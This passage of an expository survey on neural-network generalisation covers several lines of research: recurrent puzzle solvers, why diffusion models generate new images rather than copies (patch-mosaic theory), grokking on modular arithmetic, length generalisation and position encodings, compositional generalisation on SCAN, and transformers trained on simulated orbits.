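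On chess puzzles, accuracy with standard training reached 80.8% after 30 repetitions but fell to 0.9% after 50, even with recall. The critic raised the peak to 84.8%, but accuracy still fell to 11.1%. Progressive training kept accuracy at 83.5%, although a different training method mattered for large mazes.

Two models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the simpler Tiny Recursive Model, apply the same idea to hard puzzles with far fewer weights than a language model. Tran and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku grids with 20% of the cells hidden. It solved 95.5% of grids with 30% hidden, but only about 32% of grids with half hidden. Doubling its depth from 42 to 84 layers raised its score on the half-hidden grids by just 0.3 percentage points, while training with a critic raised it to 38.5%. Tran and colleagues point out that such models have no explicit way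 to check a guess and undo it. Unlike a larger maze, which needs more of the same step, a Sudoku with more hidden cells may need a kind of search that the network never learned.

### Easier training or better generalisation?

Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary residual connections help mainly by making deep networks trainable. In He and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, adding these connections improved the 18-layer network by only 0.06 percentage points, but improved the 34-layer network by 3.5 points. Without them, the 34-layer network had trouble fitting even its training images.

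*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) separates the two effects exactly for a network with one input and one hidden layer that has to classify points while keeping its weights small. It proves that a skip connection, here a direct linear link from input to output, can make training easier without changing which functions are best, because the link removes the inferior solutions at which training could otherwise get stuck. We can't infer much about deep networks from one this small.

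A more realistic test is to make deep networks trainable without skip connections. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) does this by adjusting the activation functions and initial weights so that the kernel at the start of training has a suitable shape. With a more elaborate optimiser than SGD, these networks trained about as fast as standard residual networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but generalised slightly worse.

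Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, considered that shortfall more serious, reporting that networks trained this way overfit significantly more than residual networks on ImageNet. But when Zhang and colleagues tailored ReLU-like activation functions to the network's depth, deep plain networks reached accuracies on new images competitive with residual networks of the same width and depth. Deep networks can therefore generalise this well with either residual connections or a suitable activation function.

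Both replacements still rely on architecture. They work by preventing the kernel from degenerating with depth, and a degenerate kernel slows training and worsens predictions for new inputs. So for very deep networks, we can't fully separate the benefit to training speed from the benefit to predictions.

Recall affects generalisation more directly. Recurrent networks without it could learn small mazes and solve many slightly larger ones, so they were trainable. But in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, both recall and progressive training contributed to success on much larger mazes. Recall helps because a network that runs for thousands of steps on a new maze must still have access to the maze.

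## Why do image generators make new images instead of copies?

Image generators are an unusually clear test of what a network adds to its data. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. For any finite training set, researchers can write down the best possible denoiser, and a generator that used it would output only training images. Trained diffusion models usually produce new images instead, so they must not have learned the best possible denoiser. Researchers disagree about whether this is because of the architecture, the data or the length of training.

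### The best denoiser copies

To train a diffusion model, engineers add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a training image x and give the noisy image y to a network. The network estimates x, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. Training covers noise levels from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves it in small steps towards the network's current estimate, while σ falls to zero.

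The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities. If the only possible clean images are the training images x₁, …, xₙ, and all are equally likely, this average is

f(y) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) and the weights sum to 1. This is the blending formula from the first section in its strictest form.

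Suppose each image is a single pixel and the two training images are −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to f(y) = tanh(y/σ²). For y = 0.2, the estimate is 0.20 at σ = 1, because the two images are almost equally plausible. It is 0.66 at σ = 0.5 and 0.9999 at σ = 0.2. Each step towards 1 increases the weight of that training image, which strengthens the pull towards it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes this feedback and explains why it always ends in a copy. Generation with the best denoiser exactly reverses the addition of noise, so it ends with the distribution that the noise was added to, which is the training set.

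With real images, one training image gets nearly all the weight early on. Two CIFAR-10 training images are on average 4,838 apart in pixel space, according to Yousefzadeh's measurements. If we add noise to one of them, with a standard deviation of 500 (about twice the range from black to white), an image at that average distance typically gets about 10⁻²⁰ times the weight of the original.

A classifier's loss constrains its outputs only at the training inputs. In diffusion training, the added noise can turn a training image into any other image, so the minimum of the loss determines the model's output for every possible input. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that, unlike a classifier, a diffusion model can't both memorise its training set and generalise, because a model that has fully memorised the set generates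 only copies.

In practice, most of these inputs rarely or never come up in training. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, call the regions that training misses sampling voids. They added a little noise to CIFAR-10 test images and compared a trained network with the best denoiser for the training set. The best denoiser replaced each test image with the nearest training image, while the network returned something close to the test image. With heavy noise, the two gave similar outputs. The difference that matters for new images therefore arises at low noise, far from the training images.

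### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the new images to two properties of convolutional networks. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, and locality means that each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input. They calculated the best possible denoiser under each restriction.

With equivariance alone, the formula stays the same, but the training set now includes every shifted version of every image. The generator can therefore produce only shifted copies of training images.

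With locality alone, each pixel gets its own set of weights, based only on how closely the patch around that pixel matches the patches at the same place in the training images. The feedback that drives a whole image towards one training image now works separately in each neighbourhood, so distant parts of the picture can end up matching different training images. But the top left corner must still come from the top left corner of some training image.

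With both restrictions, a patch of the new image can match any training patch from any position. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around that pixel. They call the result a patch mosaic.

The number of possible mosaics grows very quickly with the number of training images. If a picture has 16 regions, and each can independently come from either of two training images, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and only two of them are copies. With 1,000 training images, there are 10⁴⁸ combinations.

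Real patches overlap, so neighbouring regions can't vary independently. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black image and one white image, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished image is black or white, whichever is the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes can therefore be two pixels wide but not one, because with one-pixel stripes six of the nine pixels in each patch would differ from the centre pixel. A denoiser without the restrictions would produce only the two training images.

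### How well the mosaics match trained networks

The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the outputs pixel by pixel. In the abstract, the median r² (1 is a perfect match) is between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network on each of four datasets, but the detailed results give 0.90 for CIFAR-10.

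The only input the formula needs from the trained network is the patch size. Kamb and Ganguli found that this size shrinks as an image forms, so the network forms the broad layout first and the details later. In the last stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide. This would explain why image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers and limbs. At that stage, two parts of a picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so both can become trouser legs. When networks trained on pictures of clothing drew trousers with three legs, the formula often produced the same three legs.

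The edges of the image also matter. Convolutional networks usually pad an image with zeros, which gives pixels near the edge some information about where they are. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this information by treating opposite edges as adjacent, networks trained on handwritten digits produced something more like a texture than separate digits, as the theory also predicted. Kamb and Ganguli compare their mosaics with a 1999 method by Efros and Leung that synthesises textures from patches of a sample.

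Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image and so violates the theory's assumption of locality. The theory's formula still predicted the output of one such network on CIFAR-10 with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole images. In most cases, the network seemed to form a coherent object from parts of the mosaic that the theory's formula predicted, with a smoother background.

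One result fits the theory less neatly. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos, the version of the formula that best matched a U-Net was the one that takes patches only from the same position. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. Its output at any pixel can depend on the whole image, so it can use a pixel's absolute position. It did so on CelebA but mostly not on the other three datasets. Since the architecture was the same, something in the data must have made the difference.

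### Does locality come from the data?

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes from the correlations between pixels in the training images. They measured how much a network's output at one pixel changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the outputs of a U-Net and a transformer depended on similarly shaped neighbourhoods of input pixels, even though a transformer's attention connects every part of the image. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports a local bias shared by various architectures.

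Correlations can produce this behavior even in a denoiser with no built-in locality. The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, splits an image into the independent patterns along which the training images vary. It multiplies a pattern of variance v by v/(v + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, so it keeps strong patterns and suppresses those much weaker than the noise.

If two neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, their shared brightness might have a variance of 9 and their difference a variance of only 0.1. With noise of variance 1, the filter keeps 90% of the shared part and 9% of the difference, so it estimates the first pixel as about 0.50 times that pixel plus 0.40 times its neighbour. With noise of variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because averaging with similar neighbours helps mainly when the noise is heavy. The neighbourhood therefore shrinks as the noise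 falls, as it does in Kamb and Ganguli's networks.

In uniformly centred face images, pixels in one eye correlate with pixels in the other, and Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks' estimates for a pixel near one eye depended on distant parts of the face. They also changed the correlations directly by adding a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image, which made the pixels of the W vary together. When they trained a new U-Net on these images, its estimates at low noise depended on a W-shaped set of pixels.

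The W is good evidence that data can determine which pixels a network uses. But a U-Net can draw on the whole image, so its architecture allowed the W to appear. In one of Kamb and Ganguli's residual networks, each output can depend on at most 17 by 17 pixels in a single step, whatever data the network is trained on.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with the sets of pixels that the Wiener filter relies on most. The table shows how well several formulas predicted the images generated by a trained U-Net without attention. The last row shows how closely that U-Net matched another of the same design with different starting weights.

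| Prediction method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored far lower here than in their own tests. The two groups used different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the theory's accuracy depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10 and the digits, every formula scored well below the second trained network. A formula can also get a high r² while missing much of the detail in an image. The Wiener filter scored 0.82 on faces, though as a linear denoiser it can reproduce only the average face and the correlations between pixels. Much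 of its score probably comes from getting the broad areas of light and dark right.

The argument that locality comes from the data has a larger gap. The Wiener filter is the best denoiser only among linear ones. Without that restriction, the best denoiser for the same data and loss is the copying formula. Pixel correlations can therefore explain which pixels a network relies on, but not why it doesn't copy. Lukoianov and colleagues partly allow for this in their revised abstract, where they write that architectures influence quality but that their "primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

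### The same thousand faces

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several different U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and started each one from the same noise. Among other changes, they varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so let each output pixel depend on a larger area.

| Network | Generated images |
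|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, opposite edges adjacent | Images that ignore position |

All five networks had the same data, so the data's statistics can't explain these differences. Locality can't fully explain them either, because the last two networks had the same receptive field (the area that can affect one output pixel) as the standard one.

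Levine and Weiss also prove what distributions some simpler denoisers generate. A linear denoiser always produces a Gaussian distribution with the mean and correlations of its training data. It therefore generates the same images from any two datasets with the same mean and correlations, even if they differ otherwise. To test this, they trained a linear denoiser on the faces, used it to generate a new dataset, and trained another linear denoiser on that. The two denoisers produced very similar images from the same noise. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, the logarithm of the generated density is a polynomial of degree d + 1. A cubic denoiser can therefore produce two clusters along a line but not three. If all information in a denoiser passes through a layer of h units, the generated images lie on a surface of at most h dimensions.

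A narrow hidden layer can also prevent copying, even without locality. MLPs have no built-in locality, and one with 1,000 hidden units reproduced its 1,000 training faces. MLPs with 500 or 100 units generated new images, which were less detailed with 100 units than with 500.

Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture's inductive bias closely matches the distribution of the images. This conclusion has the same weakness as the similar one Teney and colleagues drew about simplicity, because nobody has measured the match between U-Nets and faces except by looking at the results. The experiments do show that an architecture can produce new images that are bad, so a theory has to explain why the new images are good as well as why they aren't copies.

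### Copying takes longer to learn

A network may also produce new images because its training stopped before copying began. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it started much later with large training sets.

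By these figures, a network trained on 1,024 faces makes good new faces from training step 100,000 to about step 300,000. With 32,768 faces, it keeps doing so until nearly step 10 million. With fewer than about 330 faces, it starts copying before the quality of its images has levelled off.

Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so that every image appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. The delay still grew in proportion to the number of images, so it can't be explained by each image appearing less often in a larger set.

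They think the likely cause is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first. The copying formula changes steeply at low noise. In the single-pixel example, its slope halfway between the two training images is 1/σ², which is 1 at σ = 1 but 100 at σ = 0.1. Before a network learns such steep changes, it learns a smoother denoiser that is close to the best one for faces in general. This explanation also depends on architecture, because the activation function strongly affects which functions a network learns first.

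Architecture can also prevent copying directly, because a network that is small enough relative to its training set can't represent the copying formula, however long it trains. Among networks that can represent it, wider ones were sooner both to produce good images and to start copying, in proportion to their width.

This complicates Levine and Weiss's experiment, because they trained every network for 500 passes through the data. Adding a pooling layer to a U-Net usually also adds weights, so the network with four pooling layers may have copied because it learned faster. With more training, the standard network might have started copying too. The distorted faces from the network with two pooling layers are harder to explain this way, because small neighbourhoods don't show the layout of a face.

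Marion and Wu confirmed the proportional delay on CIFAR-10 and consider why large diffusion models don't copy "largely resolved". They think researchers should instead ask what a network learns before it starts to copy. A generator that outputs pure noise never copies, so they distinguish novelty from fidelity, which is how closely the generated images match the true distribution. Larger training sets delayed copying and improved fidelity. Larger networks copied sooner, but their best images before copying began were also better. A simple ratio of network size to data therefore can't account for both when copying starts and how high fidelity gets.

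Marion and Wu also found that the usual scores for image quality, which measure the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, can't detect copying. The scores were nearly the same for training images and test images, even as the network went from generating new images to copying. In an intermediate phase, the scores got worse and then improved again, which existing theories had not predicted. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets, because they consider it difficult to compare architectures fairly, so their study doesn't help resolve the dispute over architecture.

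### Two networks with no training images in common

An earlier experiment partly answers their question. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split a collection of faces into two non-overlapping sets, trained a U-Net on each, and started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the images in either training set.

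This result is hard to explain if a generated face is a blend of a few particular training faces, because the two networks had no training faces in common. Each must have learned something about faces in general. The experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the architecture and how much from the data, since both networks had the same architecture and both training sets came from the same source.

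Kadkhodaie and colleagues investigated the network's role by examining how their denoisers process a given image. The denoisers break the image into patterns and shrink the weak ones, as a Wiener filter does, but their patterns change from image to image. The patterns are waves that follow the contours of objects and fill the uniform areas between them. Such patterns are known to be nearly optimal for images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, and on these images the networks came close to the best possible performance.

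Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained the networks on artificial images that vary in only a few ways. The best denoiser for these images keeps only those variations, but the networks also kept some unnecessary waves. The training data doesn't explain the extra waves, so they are evidence of a bias in the network or its training. The bias may be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further support for it in convolutional diffusion models but reports that a transformer does not appear to have it.

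### Images with only a few possible colours

In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) extended the patch theory to data made of discrete symbols. They reduced images to two, four or eight possible pixel values. The noise replaces some pixels with random values, so the natural distance between two patches is the Hamming distance, the number of pixels at which they differ.

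The best local and equivariant denoiser again averages over training patches. A patch with h mismatched pixels has a weight proportional to e^(−βh), with β = log(1 + αK/(1 − α)), where K is the number of values a pixel can take and α is the probability that the noise leaves a pixel alone. With two values and α = 0.5, each mismatched pixel divides a patch's weight by 3. At α = 0.99, it divides the weight by 199, so the closest training patches determine almost all of the average.

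Trained convolutional networks followed this formula closely when the patches were small. When each pixel could take one of eight values, the network's most likely value for a pixel matched the formula's in 92% of cases for patches 3 pixels wide, 89% for 5 and 82% for 7. There are 8⁴⁹, or about 10⁴⁴, possible patches of the largest size, but 5,000 training images contain only about 5 million patches, so most noisy patches have no close match among them. Agreement improved with more training images.

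The formula failed when the noise hid pixels instead of changing them. The best denoiser for this kind of noise looks up the training patches that exactly match all the visible pixels. If no patch matches, it produces no output, whereas a trained network always does. Even when there was an exact match, the networks' outputs often differed from the lookup's. Bechara and colleagues got a much better fit by giving mismatched patches a little weight and choosing β to suit each network. They suspect that architecture and training determine β, but they don't derive it. In these cases, the networks must generalise between patches in a way that locality and equivariance alone don't explain.

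### Is a mosaic an interpolation?

A patch mosaic combines pieces of training images instead of blending whole ones, so it can lie outside their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For example, every weighted average of a black image and a white image is a uniform grey, so a picture with both black and white areas lies outside their hull and counts as extrapolation under the hull definition. The copying formula always gives an estimate inside the hull.

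For single patches, though, the mosaic theory describes interpolation in the strictest sense. At each stage, a pixel's estimate is a weighted average over training patches, and in the finished image it is the centre of the nearest patch, which is one-nearest-neighbour prediction applied to patches. This averaging produces new images because it compares patches, and it would produce copies if it compared whole images. In this theory, the architecture limits the size of the patches, and within that limit, correlations in the data can determine which pixels belong together.

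A mosaic recombines what the examples contained, but under the recombination claim, the network also never captures the rule behind them. That depends on whether the rule fits inside a patch. The networks broke the rule that trousers have two legs, which doesn't fit into five pixels. The rule that edges continue smoothly does fit, and with enough training patches, the weighted average approaches the correct answer for any patch, whichever images the patches came from. This may be part of why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two networks agreed, but it can't be the whole reason, because the faces they generated also had a coherent layout, which small patches don't determine.

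The patch theory is least developed for networks with attention, which can coordinate distant parts of a picture. In 2025, Kamb and Ganguli left a quantitative theory of attention to future work, and in 2026 Bechara and colleagues still listed attention-based models as a next step.

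## Can a network learn the rule behind its examples?

Nobody can write down the rule that makes an image a face, so it is hard to tell whether an image generator has learned it. Researchers do know the exact rules of arithmetic, puzzles and planetary motion, so they can check whether a network's answers to new cases follow those rules, and sometimes they can find the rules in its weights. Some networks pass these tests, but others predict almost perfectly using a different method that fails when the task changes slightly.

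### Sums missing from a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. One table covered division modulo 97, arithmetic that keeps only remainders after dividing by 97. A network trained on half of this table fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. Researchers now call this delayed generalisation grokking.

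The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. As Power and colleagues point out, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. For example, modulo 5, the first four powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 4 by 3 means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹ = 2. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

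Similarity between inputs can't supply the missing answers. Suppose 3 + 5 is missing from an addition table. The most similar training examples share one number in the same place, such as 3 + 6 or 2 + 5. Changing one number changes the sum, so a method that copied the nearest example's answer would be wrong every time. Ignoring the order of the numbers would help only if 5 + 3 were in the training set.

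The same problem affects networks whose kernel stays fixed. In an infinitely wide, fully connected network, the tangent kernel between two of these inputs depends only on how many symbols they share. For a missing pair (a, b), the score of each possible answer is then the sum of two numbers, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. Averaged over the whole table, scores of this form are no higher for the correct answer than for the answer one above it, so the correct answer can't have the highest score for every pair. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that delayed generalisation on modular tasks does not occur in infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel, and links it to feature learning.

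### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with ReLU units on 30% of all sums modulo 113, or about 3,800 pairs. The network learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles.

For addition modulo 7, one step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This is correct, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

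The network carries out this addition with sines and cosines. Its first table of weights turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the size of a step. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. In the example, the right-hand side is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other answers score less than zero.

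With all 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998, almost the full score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 moves a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the 14-step circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the 35-step circle. Only the correct answer gets the full score on all five.

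Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Removing the residual connection around the MLP left accuracy unchanged.

The procedure developed gradually, although accuracy on the missing sums rose suddenly. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It built the trigonometric procedure between then and pass 9,400, while its loss on the missing sums stayed high. That loss dropped only over the next few thousand passes, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

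Without weight decay or some other technique that discourages memorisation, these networks never generalised. The division network in *Grokking* generalised without weight decay, but only after nearly a million steps. In another test by Power and colleagues, on a table of ways to reorder five objects, a network trained with weight decay needed less than half the data required with most other changes to training. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of that table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical training time by 40% to 50%. The networks failed to learn some rules within the training time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised up to 95% of the table and still failed on the rest.

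The delay itself is weak evidence about architecture. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, connect it to the size of the weights. They produced the delay on images and text, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found similar delays in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a kernel method. The procedure in a network's weights is better evidence that it can learn more than a blend of nearby examples, though more than one procedure can fit the same examples. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), earlier work found that transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza", both of which use circles.

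### Inputs longer than any in training

The missing sums were new combinations of familiar numbers. A harder test is to train a network on short sequences and then give it longer ones, which may need more memory. Checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s takes one bit of memory, however long the string is, but reversing a string requires storing all of it. A stack, where symbols are added and removed only at the top, is enough for this because the symbols come off in reverse order. Other tasks need a tape, whose entries can be read in any order.

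The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare architectures, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks and testing them on sequences longer than any in training. Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed on every task that needs more than a fixed amount of memory. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, could also handle tasks that require only counting. Only networks with a stack or a tape succeeded on tasks higher in the hierarchy. For some architectures, more training data did not improve results on the longer sequences, even though the networks fitted the training sequences perfectly.

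As with the minimum operation in graph networks, the designers supplied a useful tool, but a network with a stack still has to learn when to add a symbol and when to remove one. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten training runs for each model, so their results show what an architecture can learn, not what it usually learns. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains transformers on inputs of up to 32 tokens and tests them on inputs of up to 256. It also scores each design by the best of five runs.

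Transformers don't fit the hierarchy well, because they fail at certain tasks that need little memory but can learn some that require counting. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures instead that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks such as counting, sorting, finding the most common token and copying a sequence without repeated tokens, but not on tasks such as addition, parity and copying a sequence with repeated tokens.

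A small change to the input can turn copying from an easy task into a hard one. To copy "c a b", a transformer that has just written "a" can find "a" in the original and write the token that follows it. This method fails when a token repeats. In "a b a c", the token after "a" could be "b" or "c", so the transformer has to keep track of its place.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used its conjecture to change how problems were written out, and trained transformers that generalized to much longer inputs on both parity and addition. *Looped Transformers* instead changed the architecture to repeat the same layers as many times as the problem requires, as the recurrent maze solvers do, and this also improved results on longer inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because the random initial weights of a large transformer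 mix many computations together.

### How a transformer marks positions

Attention needs extra information to tell which token came first, and a position encoding supplies it. A learned absolute encoding gives each position its own list of trainable numbers, so training on sequences of 16 tokens never adjusts the numbers for position 17. A relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, so what the network learns about looking three places back can apply at any position. The rotary encoding, common in current language models, is relative.

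*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compared rotary (relative) and learned (absolute) position encodings on a task whose correct output at each position is the token three places earlier. Both transformers had two layers and trained on the same sequences of up to 16 tokens. On sequences of 48 tokens, the transformer with rotary positions got every token right, while the one with learned positions got 37% right. The latter was still accurate in the first 16 positions, a third of the sequence, but close to chance in the rest. Since the training data was the same, the difference came from the encoding.

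A position encoding that suits one task may not suit another. For a single attention head, *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) defines a number that one can calculate before training, without data. If it equals 1, the head generalizes exactly to longer inputs. A relative encoding reaches 1 only if the task requires the same distance at almost all positions far into the sequence and the encoding can favour that distance over every other. Looking three places back meets the first condition, but looking back at the first token does not, because the distance keeps growing. A head that fails this test can still succeed by searching for a token's content instead of its position.

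*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that rotary encoding may worsen length generalisation, because in practice it acts like looking back a fixed distance. The paper's subtitle, *A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones*, suggests that the training data also affects length generalisation.

Training can also cover more positions without using longer sequences. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the usual position numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) with randomly drawn decimal numbers. The transformer is then trained on a wide range of position values in short sequences, and it does better on longer ones. The method works with several position encodings, including rotary.

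### New combinations of known words

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks do not explain this ability. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks for it with SCAN, a set of simple commands to be translated into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

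In one study, recurrent networks translated new commands into actions almost perfectly when the training set was a random sample of all commands. Other networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, but on other verbs in all kinds of combinations, such as "walk twice" and "look twice". These networks translated only about 1% of the longer commands with "jump" correctly. Networks also did badly on commands that required more actions than any in training.

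Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved the problem with "jump" by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks and changed the words' meanings from one task to the next. Each task had a few worked examples, followed by new commands to translate. Memorising that "jump" means JUMP didn't help, so the network had to work out the word's meaning from the examples and combine it with the meanings of the other words.

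After this training, the transformer made errors on fewer than 1% of the SCAN commands that combined "jump" with other words. In a separate test with invented words, it gave the systematic answer about as often as people did, around 80% of the time. So it learned the kind of generalisation it had practised in training. However, it failed on all SCAN commands that required longer outputs than in training, a kind of generalisation it had not practised.

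### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make very accurate predictions without learning the rule researchers hoped for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

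To see whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor for planets in our solar system. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. Three of them, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, don't contain the distance between the masses. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

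The individual formulas probably mean little, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even if the answers follow no simple law. But the test shows that what the transformer learned about orbits didn't help it much with forces. It didn't need forces to predict positions. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network with a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse and continue it.

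Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), a different team, found in their follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, that this is roughly what happens once the transformer receives its inputs in a better form. In the original experiment, each coordinate was one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions are close together. It learned this only partly; the best linear formula for reading a coordinate from its representation of a symbol had an R² of 0.86. In a simpler test with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this learned map of positions depends on the number of symbols and the amount of data. Their fitted formula implies that ten times as many symbols require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Modular addition posed the same problem, but with only 113 symbols.

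They therefore gave the transformer ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training. Without the noise, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. With both changes and a record of 100 positions, the transformer's internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the record to the last two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

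A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(r₁)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends it towards the sun, and a(r₁) is the acceleration due to gravity. A transformer given only r₀ and r₁ has to compute this term or an equivalent.

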